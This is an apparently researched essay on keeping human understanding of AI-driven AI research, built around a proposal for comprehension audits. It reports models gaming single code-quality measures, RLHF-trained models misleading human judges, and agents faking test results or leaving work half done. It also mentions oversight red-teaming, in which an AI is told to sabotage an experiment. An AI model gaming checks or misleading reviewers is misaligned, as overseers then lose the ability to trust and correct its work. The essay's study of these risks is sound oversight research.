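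Other researchers have rewarded code quality more directly. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a reward for qualities such as maintainability and compared the results with those of ordinary training. This could help with untidy code, but it has the same weakness as complexity scores. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and concluded that models tend to exploit any single automatic measure of quality. Some models trained on such a measure learned to write trivial programs.

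Kadam also compared several of these methods with simply generating a number of programs and picking the one with the best score. With the same amount of computing, the training methods did clearly better only on the number of problems their own code checker reported. The review is a single-author preprint, and Kadam used AI to help screen the studies, but its main result fits the earlier evidence on complexity limits.

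Having people judge the output during training doesn't solve the problem either. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined models trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. The training made people approve of the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct, and people made more mistakes in judging them. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. The OpenAI game has some protection against this, because it checks correctness against known answers and keeps training the verifier on the sneaky solutions.

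A translator that rewrote a fast but tangled program as a plain one would need a stricter test of faithfulness than a matching final answer, because the two programs would have to behave alike on every input. Tests can show this only for the inputs tested. Bun's Rust version passed more than a million checks and still contained 19 new faults. Someone could also run the fast program and use the plain version only as an explanation, but then people wouldn't be reading the code in use.

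The human test would also have to change for code. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could tell right from wrong solutions to arithmetic problems in 45 seconds, which they describe as only one of many ways to measure legibility. Developers also have to maintain code, so a better experiment would give them the same program with two explanations, one from an ordinary model and one from a model trained to be checkable. The developers would then look for planted faults and, a few weeks later, change the program.

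## Comprehension audits for automated AI research

Researchers can plant faults in a program to test whether developers understand it. A company also needs to know whether its own engineers understand the changes they approved last month. This matters especially at companies that use AI to build their next AI models, because a mistake in the training code can affect a model that then writes more training code.

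Anthropic rated its own AI research and development and concluded that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The person corrects and approves the result but doesn't have to understand it. About 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a further automated check, and about 50 cases a week went to a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

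*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for automated AI research. If those people couldn't explain the work, development would stop until they could.

Comprehension audits are mainly meant to reduce the risk of a gradual, company-wide loss of understanding. An agent may fake a test result or leave a job half done, and a researcher who barely knows the work is less likely to notice. A researcher may also describe the task badly and never realise that the agent built the wrong thing. Once such a fault gets into a trained model, it may be undetectable, and removing it can mean retraining the model.

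### What the auditors ask, and of whom

The auditors examine a "contribution", a meaningful piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model learns, and it may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much the agents did. This goes further than LLVM's rule on author accountability, which covers one submission at a time.

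The team answers collectively, so it passes if each important aspect has at least one person who can explain it. Somebody must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that led to it, but good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the field knows little about that.

Auditors prepare without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, with a suggested limit of 90 minutes, so that people don't have time to fill gaps in their knowledge. Contributors may use an AI tool to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after the work was finished, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

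There are three grades:

| Grade | When the auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can explain every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | Gaps in a less critical area, or after an expert has left | A deadline for closing the gaps |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important area | A pause on development and on every release that depends on the work |

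A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Missing the meeting also puts the work on hold. A failure must not affect anyone's performance review.

### An audit of a data filter

Suppose an agent changes a training pipeline, the series of programs that prepares data and trains a model. It adds a filter that drops near-duplicate examples. Training takes 12% less time, the model does as well as before on maths and coding tests, and an engineer approves the change. (The change and all its numbers are invented.)

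```python
kept = []
for example in examples:
    if all(similarity(example.answer, k.answer) < 0.9 for k in kept):
        kept.append(example)
```

The filter compares only the answers. Most answers are long and differ from one another, but the data includes 20,000 examples of refusing a dangerous request, and thousands of those have almost the same answer, "I can't help with that." The filter keeps one copy of each such answer and removes 17,000 of the 20,000 examples. The next model will be trained on far fewer examples of what to refuse, and the maths and coding tests won't reveal the problem.

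The auditors might ask these questions:

| Question | Required depth | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the filter compare? | Thorough | The line that calls `similarity` |
| Why is the threshold 0.9? | Thorough | Trials of other thresholds, dated before the approval |
| Which kinds of example did it remove? | Thorough | A count of removed examples by category |
| How do you know the model didn't get worse? | Familiarity | Results with and without the filter, and a list of what the tests covered |
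| Why can the model learn maths from fewer examples? | None | None needed |

The engineer describes the pipeline well and says the filter compares whole examples. When an auditor asks her to show where, she opens the file and sees that the filter compares only answers. Neither she nor anyone else in the room can say what happened to the refusals. The team described the design well but fails on the behaviour of the code. It must now count the missing examples, repair the filter, and show the auditors that it understands the repaired version. Meanwhile, the company can't release any model trained on the filtered data.

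Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional audit of software that ranks experiments. The team explains the design correctly, but a follow-up question reveals that an unfinished experiment can outrank a finished one. An auditor who had accepted the first answer would have passed the team. Claude drafted this example and the researchers edited it, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

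Another engineer could pass with the same filter. She might say immediately that it compares only answers and removes most refusals, and that she judged the remaining 3,000 enough. That could be a serious misjudgement, but Bodkin and colleagues respond to errors of scientific judgement with recommendations if the person can discuss them. They hope this will give people less reason to hide problems. It also lets a team pass the audit with a change that makes the model less safe, so someone else still has to review the decision.

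### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they choose some contributions that look risky and others at random. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if 25% of contributions would fail, and 90 audits if 5% would.

Auditors can't infer much from one failure about how common the problem is. Even at a failure rate of 5%, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. Sampling also misses most of the poorly understood work. If a lab makes 1,000 contributions and would fail on 250 of them, 17 random audits will find about four and miss the other 246. Auditors can therefore warn a lab that it is losing understanding, but they can't certify the work they didn't examine.

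### Human review in 224 organisations

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to AI-written code. They analysed 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-written if it carried a visible trace of a coding agent, such as the agent's name among the authors. About 17% of pull requests in the final three months carried such a trace. The true share is higher, because some tools leave none.

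The researchers put 42 accounts in a separate group, "fleet operators", because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. The name suggests people running many agents, but the definition depends only on volume, and nobody checked how the accounts produced their changes.

| June 2026 | No AI detected | AI detected | Fleet operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 33,535 | 9,697 | 7,781 |
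| Share with a human review | 78.8% | 71.2% | 19.8% |
| Same share, weighted by contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% | 43.9% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |

AI-written pull requests had a lower review rate than others in every month studied, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of regular contributors. Suppose one repository has 900 pull requests, a review rate of 60% and 10 contributors, while another has 100 pull requests, a rate of 80% and 90 contributors. Counting every pull request equally gives an overall review rate of 62%, while weighting by contributors gives 78%. The lower rate for AI-written work seems to come mainly from a few busy repositories. In the projects where most regular contributors work, people reviewed AI-written changes about as often as other changes.

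Fleet operators had a much lower rate by either method. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, so coding agents can't be the whole explanation. Some of these accounts may submit routine updates that need little review. In the 332 repositories active throughout, the rate was still 43.6% in June 2026, so much of the fall to 20% came from other repositories. Even so, fleet operators' share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%, which means a growing part of the code came from accounts whose work people seldom review.

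Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half from 3.96 in early 2024, and larger pull requests explain much of the drop. Based on the published totals, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew from about 366 changed lines to 603, while the number of comments on it fell only from 1.45 to 1.10. AI-written pull requests received 1.11 comments each. Reviewers were saying somewhat less about each change and had far more to read, like those at the company that doubled its output. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines a quarter by the end of the period, up from 6,300 in early 2024. These counts include generated files, which few people would comment on.

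### What a review can't show

A fall in reviewing is worth investigating, but GitHub records only that someone reviewed a change, not what they understood. A colleague could approve the data filter after suggesting a better name for `kept`. The filter would then count as reviewed, with one comment, even though nobody knew about the missing refusals.

The engineer might also have spent a day designing the filter with the agent and understand it perfectly, in which case a lack of comments would not be evidence of poor understanding. When a contribution consists of 200 pull requests, reviewers may understand each one without knowing what they do together.

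Bodkin and colleagues also suggest looking at transcripts of people's work with agents. Auditors could check how precise the instructions were, whether people questioned the agent's choices, how long they inspected its output and whether they corrected its documentation. These measures have the same limitation, since someone may spend an hour on a file because they can't make sense of it. The researchers would use the measures only to decide where to look, and would test whether they predict audit results.

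### What understanding costs in speed

Human code review has become the constraint on development at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a share h of the original work must stay at human pace and agents do the rest s times faster, then:

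```text
overall gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)
```

Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI, and agents work 20 times as fast as people. If 10% of the original work stays at human pace, people need 10 days and the agents need 90 / 20 = 4.5 days. The project then takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast as without AI. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much human work is needed for understanding.

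| Arrangement | Human work | Agent work | Project length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human-paced work | 0 days | 5 days | 5 days | 20 |
| 2% at human pace | 2 days | 4.9 days | 6.9 days | 14.5 |
| 10% at human pace | 10 days | 4.5 days | 14.5 days | 6.9 |
| 10%, while agents keep working | 10 days | 4.5 days | 10 days | 10 |
| 10%, split between two teams | 5 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days | 10.5 |

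Auditing only a sample of contributions saves the auditors time, but it saves the engineers much less. They don't know which contributions the auditors will choose, so they have to understand all of them unless they gamble on not being chosen. Suppose auditing everything takes 10% of the original work, with 8% for understanding it and 2% for answering the auditors. Auditing one contribution in ten then lowers the human share only to 8.2%, which raises the speed gain from 6.9 to 7.8. If engineers had to understand only the contributions chosen, auditing one in five would lower the human share to 2% and raise the gain to 14.5.

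Working in parallel helps more. The proposal lets work continue until an audit fails, so people can study one change while agents start on the next. If the studying and the agents' work overlap completely, the 100-day project takes only as long as its slower part, 10 days. But by the time the team fails an audit, agents may have built a lot, including a finished model, on the change being audited.

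A 20-fold gain is well above what the evidence suggests for research as a whole. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Yet staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warns that merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour about five times faster would double the overall pace of AI progress.

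Reserving some of the work for people so that they understand it slows research more when the agents are faster. If agents double the pace of the work, keeping 10% of it at human speed reduces the overall speedup from 2x to 1.8x, a loss of 9%. If they are 20 times faster than people, the loss is about two-thirds. A lab would therefore have the most to gain from skipping the human work when its agents were doing the most.

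### Competitors that skip the audit

If two labs had these 20-times-faster agents and only one kept 10% of its work at human pace, that careful lab would take almost three years to do what the other did in one. The careless lab might eventually have to repeat a training run because of a fault nobody noticed. But it would save the time immediately, and might never discover the fault.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that labs also compete to be seen as safe. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside evaluators, and that Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to its own employees'. Comprehension audits would need such access, but neither company has promised to test what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the strongest protection would be an external mandate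 on all competing labs. Ghaffary also reports that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules in September, so American labs may have to rely on voluntary audits for some time.

There are signs of pressure in the other direction. Anthropic predicted in *When AI builds itself* that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude. A company can remove that bottleneck by hiring reviewers or by reviewing less. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July that Anthropic was at the third of his "steps of AI adoption" and pushing toward the fourth. At the third step, people intervene only in exceptional cases. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this step includes no check on what anyone understands.

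Some researchers would let AI systems do all the reviewing, which would make the audits unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an extra control, but they would not let it replace human understanding until someone makes a strong case that doing so is safe. A lab that disagrees will see working at a human pace as only a delay.

### Rehearsed answers, scarce auditors and secrets

A team could cram just before the audit meeting. Short notice, an agenda the team hasn't seen and follow-up questions all make this harder. Cramming is a bigger threat in audits of small changes, because an engineer could learn a four-line filter in ten minutes. The auditors would then depend on records from the time of the approval, which an agent may have written. The promise not to punish individuals gives people less reason to pretend they understand, but a failure can still delay a release that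 the whole team wants.

Auditors need the knowledge of subject experts, and few such experts are independent of the labs. In the proposed pilot, 22 audits would take about 1,000 auditor hours, or 45 hours per audit. At that rate, 1,000 audits a year would occupy about 25 people full-time. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore concentrate on frontier labs and rely on sampling. They also acknowledge that auditors who depend on a lab for income or access may hesitate to fail it. They would prefer mandatory audits in which the lab can't choose its auditor.

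Confidentiality is a problem mainly for outsiders. Under the proposal, an audit report would be as confidential as the work it covers, and the lab could publish a redacted copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what might remain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which relied on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

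A comprehension audit might suffer less from this. The public could learn that a lab failed three of 22 audits without learning anything about its training methods. But nobody outside the lab could tell whether the questions had been hard.

### Other proposals and a pilot

Lin and colleagues, whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, proposed earlier in 2026 that human oversight becomes meaningless below a minimum level of understanding. They would test for that level by periodically having people answer questions without AI assistance. The audits turn that idea into a procedure with grades and consequences. In another proposal, "oversight red-teaming", a company tells an AI system to sabotage an experiment and sees whether the company's safeguards catch the attempt. This tests the safeguards directly, but a company with good monitoring software could pass even if its researchers understood very little.

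Some industries already test people's knowledge. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators need a licence, and the regulator publishes standards for their exams. But examiners can prepare those questions well in advance because reactors work on well-understood principles and change far less often than an AI lab's code, whereas an AI auditor has to write new questions for every contribution.

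Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits lack real-world testing and that the grading rules are immature. Their proposed pilot would place two auditors in a frontier lab for about three months, after a two-week introduction. The auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. If one contribution in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The results wouldn't oblige the lab to stop anything. The lab's staff would spend about 150 hours on the pilot, not counting time spent introducing the auditors and giving them access.

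If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work very well, or the questions might be too easy, and the researchers admit that the pilot couldn't show which was true. One way to tell would be to give the same questions to a few engineers who had never worked on the contribution and had only an hour to read about it. If they passed too, the questions were too easy.
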